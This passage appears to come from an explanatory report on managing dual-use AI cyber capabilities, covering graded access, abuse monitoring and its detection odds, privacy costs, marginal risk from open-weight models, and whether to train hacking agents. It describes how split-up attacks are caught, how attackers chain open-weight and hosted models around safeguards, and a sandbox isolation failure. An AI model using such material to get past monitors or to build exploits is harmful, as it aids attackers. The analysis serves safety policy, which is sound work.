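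Graded permissions let a developer offer part of a capability. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 but uses it in Claude Security, a product that searches code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review. Claude Security is available to all Claude Enterprise customers, so a company without a security team can benefit from the restricted model without being able to ask it for an exploit. Some risk remains, because a customer could submit someone else's code and learn where its flaws are.

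Monitoring for patterns of abuse addresses attacks split into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose a filter flags 10% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's. One flag is weak evidence, since the attacker is only ten times as likely to cause it. But if flags are independent, the chance of at least three in 20 requests is about 32% for the attacker and 0.1% for the ordinary user, a ratio of more than 300. Security professionals trigger many flags in their work, so without verification they would look like attackers here too.

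Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Fable 5 users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent testers withheld their own test prompts for this reason. And monitoring may detect an attack only after the attacker has received something useful, whereas a filter can block the first request.

These measures work best together. A developer can exempt verified defenders from the filter for work such as exploit testing, keep blocking the few tasks that mostly help attackers, and watch verified accounts for signs of theft. This raises C but can lower r a good deal without lowering s much. If an attacker gets past these safeguards, a company's own access controls can then limit what the attacker can reach.

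### Marginal risk when an open-weight model exists

M includes only marginal risk, so it depends on what other tools attackers have. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, so attackers would gain nothing from it.

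Some developers' rules compare a model's help with what is already available elsewhere. Amazon's threshold, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, includes only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Anthropic aimed to block Fable 5 from searching for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and considered it beneficial to let it find flaws those models can find.

An open-weight model can therefore change which filter is best. Suppose attackers could use one to cause $30 million of the $40 million in losses in the earlier example. If they would switch to it when blocked, M falls to $10 million. The light filter now gives the highest net benefit, $93 million, compared with $88.5 million for the medium one. But defenders can use the open-weight model too. If it offers them $60 million of the original $100 million in value, B falls to $40 million, and the light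 filter's net benefit is only $0.9 million higher than the medium one's. A developer that subtracts what the open-weight model makes possible from M but not from B will overstate the case for loosening its safeguards.

This comparison makes more sense for each capability than for a model as a whole. In the July tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 made progress on many exploits but completed none on ExploitBench. A developer with a stronger model could relax its limits on the early steps, where blocking attackers achieves little, and keep those on complete exploits. Even then, it should test the two models together, because an attacker can use the open-weight model for the steps it can manage and the hosted one for the rest. Trajectory Labs' testers built their exploits in a similar way, though Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided.

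The argument can also justify a large total increase in damage if every developer uses it in turn. If each new release lets attackers do 10% more damage than the previous one, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the damage is about 2.6 times its original level. Regulators should therefore track the total increase as well as each model's contribution.

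### Should defenders teach AI agents to hack?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that safeguards can't keep capable agents away from attackers, who can strip the safeguards from open-weight models or develop their own models. It concludes that defenders need agents that attack, to predict which flaws attackers will use and how. A tool that only detects flaws may produce a long list without showing which ones matter most.

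One proposal begins with tests that cover every stage of an attack. Developers would then train agents to attack simulated networks, where a program can check whether each attack worked and reward the agent if it did. These agents would stay in isolated, audited environments. Developers would use the records of their attacks to train other agents that can find and fix flaws but can't attack, and would release only the defensive agents.

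The main objection is that the same training produces a better attacker, which someone could steal or misuse. Zhuo and colleagues accept that it would be very hard to ensure that only responsible researchers used such skills, and suggest limiting access to authorised people. But they also argue that access controls fail once models leak or others reproduce them, and an agent trained to attack could leak in the same way. Isolation can fail too, as it did in the Hugging Face incident five months after the paper appeared.

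Refusing to train these skills wouldn't remove the danger, because models become better at hacking as they become better at programming. OpenAI already trains specialised models for vetted defenders. In the formula, offensive training raises both B and M, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the skill. Building an exploit can show a defender which of 100 flaws to fix first, and the measured gains in finding flaws suggest this could be valuable.

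In the later stages of an attack, some uses of AI help attackers far more than defenders, according to Anthropic. Its examples include command and control, the channels through which attackers direct hijacked machines, and ways to evade security products. Zhuo and colleagues complain that existing tests leave out command and control. Defenders do need to know whether a model has these skills, but developers can test for them without training the model to improve at them.
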